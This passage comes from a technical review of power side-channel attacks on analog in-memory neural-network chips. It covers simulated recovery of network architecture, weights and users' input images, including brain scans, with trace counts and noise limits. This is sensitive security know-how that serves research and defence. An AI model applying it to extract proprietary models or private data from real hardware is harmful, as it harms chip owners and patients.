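There are also reasons to expect analog chips to leak less. Wang and colleagues mention the view that adding currents or charges on a column hides the individual values. The weights never cross a memory bus, where attackers have observed the data traffic of conventional accelerators. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues note that analog circuits do little of the switching that causes most leakage in digital chips, so they could seem naturally resistant. Noise and variation in the memory cells make attacks harder.

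These points apply to the array but mostly do not apply to the converter, which switches and handles each column's result separately. A chip's exposure therefore depends on its design. An RRAM tile with a separate supply pin for its converters could leak more than a digital chip. A tile could also leak less than a digital chip if it uses constant-sum coding and a single supply pin for everything. Only measurements on comparable analog and digital hardware can show which case is more typical.

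## Simulated attacks that recover the network's architecture

An attacker who cannot work out individual weights from the supply current may still learn how many layers a network has and how large they are, because these determine which parts of the chip run and for how long. For analog arrays, the evidence for this comes from simulations, starting with an attack on memory that computes logic functions instead of neural networks.

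### Logic functions in resistive memory

In *SCARE* (2021), Sayyah Ensan, Nagarajan and colleagues simulated what they believed was the first attack to reverse-engineer a function computed inside memory. RRAM can compute functions such as "(a and b) or (c and d)", which a company may want to keep secret. The attacker first looks for the function's structure, meaning how many terms the "or" joins and how many inputs each "and" has.

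One of the two attacked designs, Dynamic Computing In Memory (DCIM), computes all the "and" terms in one array and combines them with "or" in a second array one cycle later. The attacker first sets every input to 1, which makes every term 1. Each term charges the second array's output wire through its own cell, so the current increases with the number of terms. The attacker then sets every input to 0 and measures the current in the first array, which depends on the number of inputs per term. To determine both numbers, the attacker compares the currents with profiles from test chips or simulations, which makes this a profiled attack. The attacker then tries input patterns on the chip to find which inputs belong to which term. For the example function, this takes 6 patterns instead of all 16.

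The other design, Memristor Aided Logic (MAGIC), writes each result by switching an output cell, and the time this takes depends on the gate. The attacker can also put all input cells into their high-resistance state $R$ and measure the steady current under a voltage $V$. For a gate with $n$ inputs,

$$I_{\text{AND}} = \frac{V}{(n+1)R}, \qquad I_{\text{OR}} = \frac{V}{R}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}$$

because the input cells of an AND gate form a chain, while those of an OR gate sit side by side. Going from seven to eight inputs lowers the AND current by 11 per cent but raises the OR current by only 1.6 per cent. The simulated switching times had a similar pattern: they separated AND gates of different sizes clearly, but the times of OR gates overlapped.

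Sayyah Ensan and colleagues ran these tests in a standard circuit simulator with 65 nm transistors and random variation in the cells and transistors. In DCIM, each extra term raised the current by at least 5 microamperes on average, but variation made seven terms hard to distinguish from eight. The simulations did not include measurement noise, on the assumption that the attacker would average it out.

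The results do not apply directly to a crossbar. According to the same paper, an array for matrix-vector products can compute nothing else, so an attacker already knows the type of operation. The attacker can only try to learn the size of each product, how often the chip computes it, and the order of the products.

### A power simulator built from 28 nm circuit data

Wang and colleagues asked these questions about the RRAM tile described earlier, in a paper accepted for publication in March 2023. They first needed realistic power traces, but existing simulators of in-memory chips mainly calculated totals, such as the energy for one image, and a full circuit simulation of many tiles would have taken too long.

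Their simulator uses stored power values for the digital logic and the ADC's comparator, and formulas for the memory array and the ADC's capacitors. For the digital logic, they designed the circuits in a 28 nm process from the chip manufacturer TSMC, divided them into one-bit units, and stored the power each unit draws when its output rises or falls. They recorded the comparator's power at input steps of 100 millivolts. The simulator adds the power of all the components to produce one trace per tile, with ten billion samples per second.

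The circuit data make the size and timing of the signals plausible, but the traces are cleaner than real ones because the simulator does not model the wires and capacitors that blur fast signals between a tile and the attacker's instrument.

The simulated chip ran a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition design dating from 1989. Its inputs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker did not know the network but, as described earlier, knew the tile's hardware, recorded every tile separately and could pause between pictures. Without the pauses, the chip would start on a second picture while the first was still passing through, and the activity of different layers would overlap.

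### From 23 traces to a network

The traces showed activity in 23 tiles. The table lists how LeNet fills them, and the attacker has to work backward from the tile activity to the network's architecture. An array operation here is one complete matrix-vector product, covering all eight input bits.

| Layer | Array operations per picture | Rows used | Columns used | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 6 kernels of 5 × 5 | 784 | 75 | 24 | 1 |
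| Convolutional, 16 kernels of 5 × 5 | 100 | 150 | 64 | 2 |
| Fully connected, 120 outputs | 1 | 400 | 480 | 16 |
| Fully connected, 84 outputs | 1 | 120 | 336 | 3 |
| Fully connected, 10 outputs | 1 | 84 | 40 | 1 |

The attacker first groups the 23 tiles by start time. Tiles that hold parts of the same layer start together, so this gives five layers, and sorting the groups by start time gives the layers' order.

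The attacker can then determine each layer's type by counting array operations. Each input bit leaves one pattern of array surge and converter activity in the trace, and eight patterns make up one operation. A tile that performs only one operation per picture belongs to a fully connected layer, and a tile that performs more belongs to a convolutional layer. The simulated attack identified two convolutional and three fully connected layers this way. The number of operations also equals the number of positions in a convolutional layer's output, so 784 operations mean an output of 28 by 28 positions.

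The number of outputs follows from how long the ADCs run. A full tile has 128 columns. After the chip has subtracted the negative weights' currents from the positive ones, 64 results remain, and four ADCs need 16 rounds to convert them. Each round thus represents eight columns. In the 16-tile layer, the ADCs of four tiles stopped after 12 rounds, which means that these tiles used only 96 columns. If one in four tiles is partly filled, each partly filled tile has three full ones beside it. Every output takes four columns, so the layer has

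$$\frac{3 \times 128 + 96}{4} = 120$$

outputs. The same method gave 6 and 16 kernels for the convolutional layers, and 84 and 10 outputs for the other two.

The calculation can fail in two ways that do not arise with LeNet. One round covers two outputs, so a layer with 119 outputs would look the same as one with 120, but all the layer sizes in LeNet are even. The formula also divides the number of tiles by the number of partly filled ones, which is zero when a layer's number of outputs is a multiple of 32, because the outputs then fill the columns exactly. Layers with 64, 128 or 256 outputs are common in modern networks. For these, the attacker would have to work out the arrangement of the tiles in another way, for example from tiles with unused rows, which draw less power.

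For the kernel size of the first layer, the attacker needs only arithmetic. A kernel of width $K$, moved $S$ pixels at a time over a picture of width $W_{\text{in}}$ with $P$ pixels of padding on each side, gives an output of width

$$W_{\text{out}} = \frac{W_{\text{in}} - K + 2P}{S} + 1$$

The layer fits into one tile, so three colour channels times $K^2$, where $K$ is the kernel width, cannot exceed 128 rows. If $K$ is odd, as in most networks, it must be 1, 3 or 5. Only a width of 5 reduces 32 pixels to 28.

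The second convolutional layer extends over two tiles, one above the other. The attacker compares the average power of their arrays over the whole computation. If the lower array draws a fifth as much power as the full one above it, about a fifth of its 128 rows are in use. This estimate is rough because the power also depends on the weights and the input image. But the layer's total number of rows must equal the six channels from the previous layer times the square of the kernel width, so the estimate only has to be good enough to pick the nearest possible width. Wang and colleagues found the correct width of 5 for every image they tried.

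This test was easier than it sounds, because only two kernel widths were possible. With six channels and two tiles, the number of rows must lie between 129 and 256, and only widths of 5 and 6 give a number in that range. The lower array uses 22 of its rows, or 17 per cent, and the estimate would have to exceed 42 per cent before the calculated width rounded to 6.

Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring outputs, use digital logic and have no tile of their own, so the attacker infers them from mismatched dimensions between layers. The second convolutional layer produces 10 by 10 positions, but the next layer takes 400 inputs, or 5 by 5 positions in 16 channels, so 2 by 2 pooling must lie between them. Between the two convolutional layers, the attacker tries different values of padding and stride. An output of width 10 could come from an input of width 14, which requires 2 by 2 pooling of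 the 28 by 28 outputs, or from an input of width 28 with a stride of 3 and no pooling. The second layer's delayed start pointed to pooling.

The attack correctly recovered the number, type, order and size of LeNet's layers. Unlike some earlier attacks on digital chips, it did not recover the activation functions, and it was not designed to recover weights.

### How much noise the attack tolerates

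Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces and reduced the sampling rate. The table shows when the attacker could still count the columns.

| Samples per second | No noise | 1 mW | 2 mW | 3 mW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Success | Success | Success | Fails on fully connected layers |
| 1 billion | Success | Success | Fails on fully connected layers | Fails on fully connected layers |
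| 500 million | Success | Fails on fully connected layers | Fails | Fails |
| 200 million | Fails on fully connected layers | Fails | Fails | Fails |

To count the columns, the attacker has to find the point in each step where the array finishes and the ADCs start. A 20-nanosecond step contains 200 samples at 10 billion samples per second, but only four at 200 million. As the sampling rate falls, the attack fails first on fully connected layers, because they perform only one operation per image. A convolutional layer repeats its operation hundreds of times, which gives the attacker more chances to find the boundary.

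The attacker could recover the kernel size despite more noise. At 10 billion and 1 billion samples per second, the attack succeeded at every noise level up to 3 mW. At 500 million, it succeeded with up to 1 mW of noise, and also at 2 mW if the attacker could locate the array's part of the trace. At 200 million, it failed even without noise. The paper attributes the attack's tolerance for noise to averaging over many operations. The short list of possible kernel sizes must have helped too.

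An attacker who controls the input could do better than these results suggest by running the same picture repeatedly and averaging the traces. Averaging nine aligned traces reduces 3 mW of random noise to 1 mW. At a supply voltage of 0.9 V, 1 mW corresponds to about 1.1 mV across a one-ohm shunt. Wang and colleagues cite oscilloscopes that take 256 billion samples per second with a noise floor of hundreds of microvolts, so the measuring equipment is not the main obstacle.

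However, the simulated noise is random, so averaging repeated recordings of the same picture reduces it. An attacker who records several tiles at once also picks up signals from the other tiles, which are not random and do not average out this way.

### How far the assumptions hold

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can record a separate trace for every tile. Wang and colleagues suggest etching away the chip's protective layers to reach the supply lines of single tiles, or using an electromagnetic probe small enough to isolate one. Either method requires a laboratory, and larger networks take more work because they fill more tiles. At 4,096 weights per tile, this LeNet's roughly 62,000 weights would fill at least 15 tiles, while a network with ten million weights would fill at least 2,400.

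An attacker limited to a shared supply pin could still learn something about the architecture. In the 16-tile layer, all the ADCs run for 12 rounds, and then those in four tiles stop. If no other layer is active, the ADCs' combined power then falls by about a quarter. From this drop the attacker could infer, as from the separate traces, that a quarter of the tiles are partly filled and that these use 96 columns. However, if all 16 rounds fit into one 20-nanosecond step, each lasts at most 1.25 nanoseconds, and the supply network that Sapui modelled would almost completely smooth out changes that fast. Slower ADCs would make the drop easier to see. Wang and colleagues did not test an attack on the combined trace.

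Experience with digital chips also suggests that combined traces are harder to interpret. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side-channel attacks, describes an attack on a commercial accelerator in which repeated patterns in the trace reveal how many layers a simple network has. According to the survey, this is harder on hardware that performs many operations in parallel.

The attack also depends on how the chip distributes the network. The simulated chip never puts two layers in one tile, although the first layer of LeNet uses only 11 per cent of its tile's cells. A manufacturer might place several small layers in the same array to save chip area, and the attacker's rule of one start time per tile would no longer hold. In networks with parallel branches, two layers that start together look like one. The test for layer types would misclassify a fully connected layer in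 a language model as convolutional, because the layer runs once for every word or word fragment. Wang and colleagues expect their method to work on any network made of convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers, but they tested only LeNet.

Knowing the hardware is a more realistic requirement. Every copy of the chip has the same design, so anyone who can buy one can open it and examine it under a microscope. But if the tile had eight ADCs and the attacker assumed four, every column count would be half its true value. The manufacturer can also make the timing uninformative, for example by running the ADCs of every tile for all 16 rounds, as the paper proposes.

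### Tests since 2022

Sorrentino and colleagues, who surveyed publications up to June 2026, state that nobody has confirmed the attack on a manufactured RRAM chip. They describe no other attack, on hardware or with a larger network, that recovers a network's architecture from an analog array.

Attacks have recovered architectures from measured traces on digital accelerators. Sorrentino and colleagues contrast the RRAM simulation with MERCURY, an attack on an NVIDIA accelerator implemented on a reconfigurable chip. MERCURY recorded small fluctuations in the supply voltage and used a trained model to translate them into a list of layers, with an error rate below 1 per cent. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay also recovered architectures from the power and timing of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design. These results make the general idea more credible, since the order and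 duration of layers affect the power of any chip. They do not test the steps specific to analog tiles, such as counting columns from the run time of the ADCs.

*Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) describes the first measured power attack on a manufactured analog chip. The attack recovered input images, under the assumption that the attacker already knew the size of the array. The chip performs all the network's convolutions on a single charge-domain array, so an attacker could not group tiles by start time or compare the power of full and partly filled tiles.

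## Simulated attacks that recover the weights

The weights of a network on an analog chip are harder to recover than its layer sizes, because thousands of cells contribute to the supply current at once. The measured attack by Wilhelmstätter and colleagues recovered input images, so the evidence on weights comes from simulations. Some of these show only that the supply current depends on the weights, while others reconstruct the weights one by one.

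### Leaking converters and a silent crossbar

Sapui and Tahoori (2024), in *Power Side-Channel Analysis and Mitigation for Neural Network Accelerators*, simulated an accelerator that used resistive memory cells to process MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their attacker chooses the inputs, measures the power consumption, and knows the crossbar's size and the type of ADC, but does not know the network and cannot probe single cells.

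The simulation gave each cell a slightly different resistance, passed the current through a model of the supply network and added random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 decibels, so the noise had a tenth of the signal's amplitude.

The attack used CPA, with the number of ones in a binary value as its power model. Such a model can reveal a weight through an ADC. For example, an attacker may want to know whether the weight of the only active cell is 3 or 5.

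| Input | Output for weight 3 | Ones | Output for weight 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 |

The attacker keeps the weight whose counts correlate better with the measured power. This attack could not distinguish a weight of 6 from a weight of 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of ones unchanged. The number of ones is also only a rough guide to an ADC's energy. For the three-bit converter described earlier, the correlation between the two is −0.76. The attacker can still use a negative correlation, because the attack only needs a consistent relation.

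In the simulation, the CPA succeeded within 7,000 traces on the ADCs alone and within 8,000 on the whole design, but it failed on the crossbar alone even with a million. The leakage test likewise detected leakage from the ADCs and the whole design after a few thousand traces, and none from the crossbar. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so any correlation in the crossbar's current must have been less than about a twelfth of that in the ADCs' current.

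The small difference between 7,000 and 8,000 traces suggests that the rest of the design added little unrelated variation. In this simulation, an attacker would have gained little from measuring the ADCs separately.

The crossbar result is hard to reconcile with circuit theory, because the total current of a resistive crossbar depends on its inputs and row sums. The discrepancy may arise because the simulated measurement left out the row drivers, which supply most of that current.

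The noise level also favours the attacker. If the 20 decibels refer to the full variation of the supply current, the noise barely affects the correlation. With noise ten times as large as the signal, the attack on the ADCs would need about 100 times as many traces, or roughly 700,000.

### Why more reliable cells can leak more

Sapui and Tahoori concluded that more reliable memory cells make the accelerator less secure. They call a cell reliable when the ratio between its two resistances is high. A high ratio helps the chip distinguish stored values, but it also increases the difference in current that the attacker tries to detect.

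For instance, a cell that can be set to 50 or 100 microsiemens passes 10 or 20 microamperes at 0.2 V, a difference of 10 microamperes. If the lower conductance falls to 10 microsiemens, the difference grows to 18 microamperes, and with the same noise the attacker needs less than a third as many traces. Lowering it to 1 microsiemens increases the difference only to 19.8 microamperes.

Sapui's thesis compares several memory technologies, though on an encryption task. The simulated chips compute XOR, a logic operation common in encryption, on a secret eight-bit key. The table gives the number of traces a CPA needed to find the key, averaged over ten chips.

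| Memory | Cell variation only | With supply network | With supply network and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | 21 | 41 | 47 |
| RRAM | 111 | 197 | 211 |
| Magnetic memory | 143 | 189 | 228 |
| SRAM | 212 | 276 | 322 |

Phase-change memory, which typically has a large ratio between its resistances, was the easiest to attack. RRAM and magnetic memory are too close to rank, because the difference of 17 traces is within the spread between individual chips. Sapui notes that RRAM gives larger signals than magnetic memory, but they fluctuate more.

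The effect of mismatch, the random differences between cells programmed to the same value, is less clear. Sapui and Tahoori treat it as the source of the leakage. Mismatch can create leakage in a circuit whose currents would otherwise balance, because each input activates a different set of deviations. In an unbalanced circuit, it acts mostly as noise for the attacker, because the deviations are unrelated to the intended weights.

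### Estimates for a single layer

For neural networks, Sapui first simulated a layer in which each column's current feeds a circuit that computes tanh, an activation function with outputs between −1 and 1. Sixteen rows are active at a time. The supply current has an array phase, when the columns charge, and an activation phase, when the tanh circuits respond.

The attacker needs a prediction for each phase. For the array phase, Sapui uses the charging curve described earlier. For the activation phase, the prediction follows the slope of tanh:

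$$p = \operatorname{sech}^2(\gamma G)$$

where $G$ is the total conductance of the column's active cells and $\gamma$ is a fitted constant. The slope is 1 at zero, 0.42 at $\gamma G = 1$ and 0.07 at $\gamma G = 2$, so differences between strongly conducting columns hardly show in this phase.

For each guess of the weights, the attacker calculates both predictions for all known inputs and correlates each with its own part of the trace. The best guess has the largest sum of the two absolute correlations. With two possible values per cell, 16 active cells allow 65,536 guesses, which a computer can test quickly. With 16 levels per cell, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ guesses, so the attacker would have to drive fewer rows or guess a few weights at a time and treat the others as noise.

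The next table lists the correlations, with the estimated number of traces in brackets. Decoupling capacitance is the capacitance on the chip and board that steadies the supply voltage.

| Memory and decoupling capacitance | Array phase | Activation phase |
|---|---|---|
| RRAM, low | 0.21 (567) | 0.14 (1,276) |
| RRAM, medium | 0.24 (435) | 0.16 (977) |
| RRAM, high | 0.27 (343) | 0.18 (772) |
| Magnetic, low | 0.18 (772) | 0.11 (2,067) |
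| Magnetic, medium | 0.20 (625) | 0.13 (1,480) |
| Magnetic, high | 0.23 (473) | 0.15 (1,112) |

Sapui used $N \approx z^2/\rho^2$ with $z = 5$ to calculate these trace counts from the correlations, instead of counting the traces an attack used. As with the earlier estimates, ruling out a wrong guess that resembles the right one would take many more traces.

More decoupling capacitance helps the attacker, which is surprising because it smooths the signal. The capacitance may remove more of the fast, unrelated fluctuations than of the slower signal from the array. The correlations in the table also rise in the activation phase, although Sapui writes that extra capacitance makes that phase harder to see.

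These estimates also conflict with the 2024 simulation. In the thesis, the array phase leaks more strongly than the activation phase, and a few hundred traces should be enough to detect the leakage. Sapui and Tahoori found no leakage from the crossbar after a million traces. The thesis uses a more detailed power model than their count of ones, which could explain why its CPA does better, but not why the 2024 leakage test, which needs no power model, also found nothing. The array phase in the thesis may include current from circuits outside the crossbar, but the conflict remains unresolved.

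Sapui also reports that after 1,000 traces the attack's success rate was 100 per cent with six-bit ADCs, 97 per cent with eight-bit ADCs and 90 per cent with ten-bit ADCs. If the 97 per cent applies to each weight independently, the attacker would get all 16 weights in a column right 61 per cent of the time.

### Three layers on one supply

In a larger simulation, Sapui connected three layers of RRAM to one supply with medium decoupling capacitance. The signal became weaker with each layer.

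| Layer | Array phase | Activation phase |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 (517) | 0.15 (1,112) |
| Second | 0.17 (866) | 0.12 (1,737) |
| Third | 0.12 (1,737) | 0.09 (3,087) |

The trace counts in brackets again come from the formula. Tanh compresses each layer's results before they reach the next, so the inputs to the third layer vary less than those to the first. The attacker chooses only the inputs to the first layer. To predict the second layer's current, the attacker must calculate the first layer's outputs, so any errors in the recovered first-layer weights carry over.

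Ordinary CPA works less well because the layers' currents overlap, so Sapui proposes a profiled attack instead. The attacker cuts each trace into one section per layer and condenses each section into a few numbers that capture at least 90 per cent of the variation. The attacker has already recorded how these numbers are distributed for every possible set of weights, and guesses the set that makes the victim's numbers most likely across all layers combined.

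A simple classifier used the frequencies in a section of the signal to assign it to the right layer in 84 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the decoupling capacitance. This identifies the layer but not its weights. Sapui does not report what share of the weights was recovered for the three-layer network.

The same chapter does report how much data an attack recovered from hyperdimensional computing, a machine-learning method that represents each class by a long binary vector. The memory that stores these vectors compares a query with all of them at once and uses the least power when the query matches one. An attacker can therefore search for a stored vector one byte at a time. Sapui's simulated attack recovered 28 of 32 bytes with 338 candidate queries. A crossbar that computes weighted sums does not reveal in this way whether a partial guess is correct.

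### Recovering every weight of a small crossbar

*Analog CiM Security Analysis* (Goudzwaard, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes an attack that recovered all the weights of an RRAM crossbar with 32 rows and 4 columns, apparently in simulation. The weights are ternary (−1, 0 or 1). The ADCs use oscillators, like those that Siyadatzadeh and colleagues studied in *TraceFormer*.

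The attacker first profiles the power to learn how many weights of each value each row contains, for instance two weights of 1, one of 0 and one of −1. The attacker then applies different patterns to the crossbar and infers the position and value of each unknown weight from how the patterns affect the power.

The first stage finds how many of a row's weights have each value. For a row of four ternary weights, this reduces the possible arrangements from 81 to at most 12.

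Input patterns that activate several rows can reveal the positions of weights. For example, suppose an array has two columns, and two of its rows each contain one weight of 1 and one of −1. When the attacker drives both rows together, the column results are 2 and −2 if the equal weights share a column, and both are 0 otherwise. Suppose also that each column has an oscillator that runs at 150 MHz for a result of 0 and 25 MHz faster for each additional unit. The two oscillators then run at 200 and 100 MHz in the first case, and both run at 150 MHz in the second. The total number of pulses is the same in both cases, so the timing of the pulses would reveal the difference but the average power would not.

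The ternary weights make this attack easier. A pair of cells can store a ternary weight with only two conductance levels. If these are 1 and 100 microsiemens, they are 99 microsiemens apart, compared with 6.6 for neighbouring levels in the 16-level cells that Wang and colleagues modelled. At the same noise level, the attacker would need only 1/225 as many traces to distinguish the two levels.

The small number of columns also helps the attacker. With 16 columns instead of 4, knowing the distribution of a row's weights still leaves up to about two million possible arrangements. An attack on a wide crossbar would depend on how well the attacker can separate the signals of ADCs that run at the same time.

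### When the attacker can isolate a single cell

In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack that avoids this problem with a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. The Trojan let the attacker measure the effect of one cell at a time, and the attack recovered more than 90 per cent of the weights.

The simulated network had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 41,000 weights. It recognised handwritten digits with about 93 per cent accuracy. The attacker knew its architecture and had a library of power traces for different ADC input currents, so this was a profiled attack. The simulation included differences between cells, variations in the ADC circuits, and background noise like that of a nearby processor.

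In the attack by Wu and colleagues, the share of weights recovered depended on the resolution of the ADC. Two more bits raised it from 64.1 to 97.1 per cent for one type of ferroelectric memory, and from 94.4 to 97.8 per cent for one type of RRAM. An ADC designed for the summed current of many cells may not respond to the small current of one, and a finer ADC detects more of these currents. In Sapui's simulation, a finer ADC slowed the attack because the attacker needed more traces. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured how many weights the attacker could detect, while Sapui measured how quickly the attacker could confirm a guess.

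The missing weights had little effect on the copied network's accuracy. With five-bit ADCs, the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by at most 2.65 percentage points for all four memory types, and some copies were more accurate than the original. The attacker set the missing weights to the minimum conductance. This works because the cells that fail to trigger the ADC have the smallest currents, and their conductance is already close to the minimum.

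Wu and colleagues expect an attack without a Trojan to be harder, because the attacker must work out which weight caused which part of the signal. The attacker can still drive a single row of the first layer so that each ADC receives the current of one cell, but several ADCs run at once and their signals overlap in the trace. In deeper layers, the attacker cannot directly choose which row to drive. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to power traces whose signals have been separated, and an ordinary buyer of the chip should expect to recover less.

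By contrast, the photon-emission readout that Read and colleagues described in 2022 relies on light from the chip instead of its supply current.

### What row sums are worth to an attacker

Row sums show roughly which pixels a network is most sensitive to. To measure how much this helps an attacker, Merkel simulated attacks on the one-layer networks described earlier, which ran on ideal crossbars and classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs.

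In the first test, the attacker could not see the network's outputs and changed only the pixel in each image whose row had the largest sum. This lowered accuracy more than changing a random pixel. Row sums do not reveal the signs of the weights, so the attacker had to guess whether to make the pixel brighter or darker. Making it brighter worked best. How much the row sums helped varied strongly with the images and the type of output layer.

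Changing more pixels made the attack less successful, because the attacker had to guess which direction to change each one. The chance of guessing every direction correctly is one in two for one pixel and one in 1,024 for ten.

Finding the largest row sum takes one measurement per input, or 784 for an MNIST image. Merkel suggests that a search could need fewer measurements for digits, because neighbouring pixels have similar row sums. Such a search is less promising for the photographs, where the row sums change abruptly from one pixel to the next.

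In the second test, the attacker could see the outputs as well and trained a substitute network to imitate the victim. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{power}}$$

where the first term measures how far the substitute's outputs differ from the victim's and the second term does the same for the power. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the power counts, and small values of up to 0.01 worked best. The attacker then calculated changes to the images that would mislead the substitute and tried them on the victim.

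Adding power readings made the attack on digits up to about 20 per cent more effective at lowering the victim's accuracy. The largest gains came when the attacker could see the raw outputs instead of only the chosen class. For photographs, the gain was at most about 6 per cent, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Merkel suggests that one reason may be the low accuracy of a one-layer network on photographs.

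The power readings helped only when the attacker made a moderate number of queries. A digit network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs has 7,840 weights. Each query returns ten output values, and the power reading adds one more. If the outputs are linear and noise-free, 784 independent queries determine all the weights without power readings. Row sums are most useful when the device limits the number of queries or hides its outputs. Real networks have several layers, and Merkel did not test whether row sums help against those.

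### Larger chips and longer measurements

If 108 tiles like Sapui and Tahoori's shared one supply, the attack would need about 864,000 traces instead of 8,000, by the same scaling as for row sums. An attacker recording 1,000 traces per second could collect them in less than 15 minutes, so the number of traces alone would not prevent the attack.

Keeping the conditions stable for that long may be harder. Sapui simulated the memory cells at a fixed 27 °C, but a working chip warms up, and its conductances and supply current change with temperature. Averaging does not remove this slow drift. The attacker could reduce its effect by alternating between inputs and comparing only traces recorded close together.

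The attacks also depend on detailed knowledge of the hardware. Wu and colleagues allowed for differences in manufacturing, voltage and temperature when they built their library of traces, so the library is more realistic than a profile of one ideal chip. To attack a real product, an attacker would need to record a similar library on other copies of the chip.

Sapui and Tahoori's CPA on the ADCs succeeds after 7,000 traces, but a trace count alone gives little indication of whether the stolen network is usable. Wu and colleagues instead loaded the recovered weights into a copy of the network and measured its accuracy. A copy can work well even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, so tests on manufactured chips could report both the trace count and the copy's accuracy.

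## Simulated attacks that recover the user's input

An attack on the user's input may have to work with a single trace, because a private picture may pass through the chip only once. Attacks usually target the first layer, because it processes the picture before the network has transformed it.

### How power readings form a picture

A convolutional layer computes one product for each position of its window on the image. An attacker can therefore obtain a picture by taking one power reading per product and arranging the readings by window position.

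Suppose the window covers 3 by 3 pixels and all rows of the crossbar have the same sum, so each reading is proportional to the sum of nine pixels. If the left half of the image is black (pixel value 0) and the right half is grey (100), the readings across the boundary are 0, 300, 600 and 900. The sharp edge becomes a short ramp but stays in place, and larger shapes remain easy to recognise.

A fully connected first layer doesn't give the attacker such a picture, because it performs only one product per image. With eight-bit inputs, the attacker gets only eight array readings, one for each bit.

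### A simulated attack on brain scans

Wang and colleagues built their 2023 attack, PowerGAN, on this effect. The simulated RRAM chip runs a U-Net, a convolutional network that marks regions in an image, here tumours in brain MRI scans. The tiles and the attacker's access to them are the same as in the 2022 attack on network architecture. The attacker does not know the network, but has to find the tiles that hold its first layer. The paper relies on the 2022 attack for this step.

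At each window position, the attacker divides the trace into eight steps, one per input bit, and each step into an array phase and an ADC phase. The attacker then weights the eight energy readings from the array by place value and adds them up, and does the same for the ADCs. Each scan therefore produces two pictures, one from the array and one from the ADCs.

The weighting also reduces noise relative to the signal. If the eight readings have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the total is √(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 16,384) ≈ 148 times as large as in one reading. The largest possible signal is 255 times as large, so the ratio of noise to signal falls to 58 per cent of its value for one reading.

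A scan of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 window positions. Each position takes eight steps of 20 nanoseconds, so the first layer takes about 10 milliseconds, or 105 million samples at ten billion samples per second. Simulating full traces for thousands of scans would have taken too long, so Wang and colleagues wrote a faster simulator that calculates only the array power and the ADC energy of each step. They therefore didn't have to find the phases in a noisy trace, as a real attacker would.

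Without noise, both pictures showed the brain, and the array picture was more detailed. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to 20 per cent of the largest value in each picture. At 20 per cent, the outline of the skull remained visible, but the brain inside it disappeared.

### Restoring the picture with a trained network

Wang and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network to recover the scan from the noisy pictures. Its generator turns the two power pictures into a scan. Its discriminator receives a scan together with the power pictures and estimates whether the scan is real or generated. Training the two networks against each other makes the generator's scans harder to distinguish from real ones. The discriminator classifies patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of the whole image, which encourages fine detail.

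The experiment used 3,143 scans and 200 passes through the training data. At 20 per cent noise, the generator produced the general shape of the brain and a highlighted tumour after five passes. The images had a tile pattern until about the twentieth pass. Further training added folds of the cerebral cortex and placed the tumour more precisely. In the finished reconstructions, the tumour and the large structures matched the originals at every noise level. More noise blurred the images slightly, removed some folds and added others that were not in the originals.

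Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats noise injection, a defence in which the chip consumes random amounts of extra power to hide the signal. The simulation models injected noise and measurement noise the same way, as random values added to the finished pictures. An attacker who trains the generator on a protected chip also records the chip's noise, so the generator can learn to remove it. The result applies to noise of up to 20 per cent, the highest level tested.

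An attacker with a single trace cannot average over time but can average over neighbouring positions. Averaging a 3 by 3 block of readings cuts the noise to a third, from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. This blurs the picture further and removes narrow folds, but preserves a tumour many pixels wide.

### How much of the reconstruction is real

Wang and colleagues' claim that their attacker needs no knowledge of the network holds for its architecture and weights, but the generator still has to learn how the first layer turns a scan into power readings. The attacker therefore needs traces of similar scans on the same chip, or on a copy with the same weights, and has to collect new ones if the developer changes the first layer. An attacker who controls the inputs could do this quickly, since the first layer would process all 3,143 scans in about 33 seconds. As in other profiled attacks, traces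 from a copy might not match the victim's chip well, but the simulation did not test this.

The added folds are a more serious problem. The discriminator rewards scans that look real, so invented detail can be as sharp as recovered detail. A generator trained only on brain scans would probably produce a brain scan even from pure noise. An attacker without the original scan could not tell which folds belong to the patient.

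The paper shows four reconstructed scans as examples, without a similarity score such as SSIM. It does not check whether each reconstruction resembles the correct scan more than it resembles other patients' scans, and it does not try scans unlike those in the training set. Both tests would help measure how much the generator recovers.

It also describes the split into training and test scans only as random. A brain scan consists of many parallel slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. If slices from the same patient were in both sets, the generator trained on near copies of some test images.

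The position of a large tumour is the more credible part of the result, because large shapes remain visible after blurring and averaging. Inputs can also be recovered without a generator, as Wilhelmstätter and colleagues showed when they used the same weighting by bit on a fabricated charge-domain chip and recovered a recognisable scan.

### Analog classifiers on plastic film

Two more simulations of input recovery, both from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, target flexible electronics. These circuits use thin-film transistors on plastic and could be used in smart bandages and other wearable devices. A circuit holds at most a few thousand transistors, so it usually runs one small network, whose weights the manufacturer builds in permanently. Flexible circuits also have little protective packaging, so an attacker can access them more easily.

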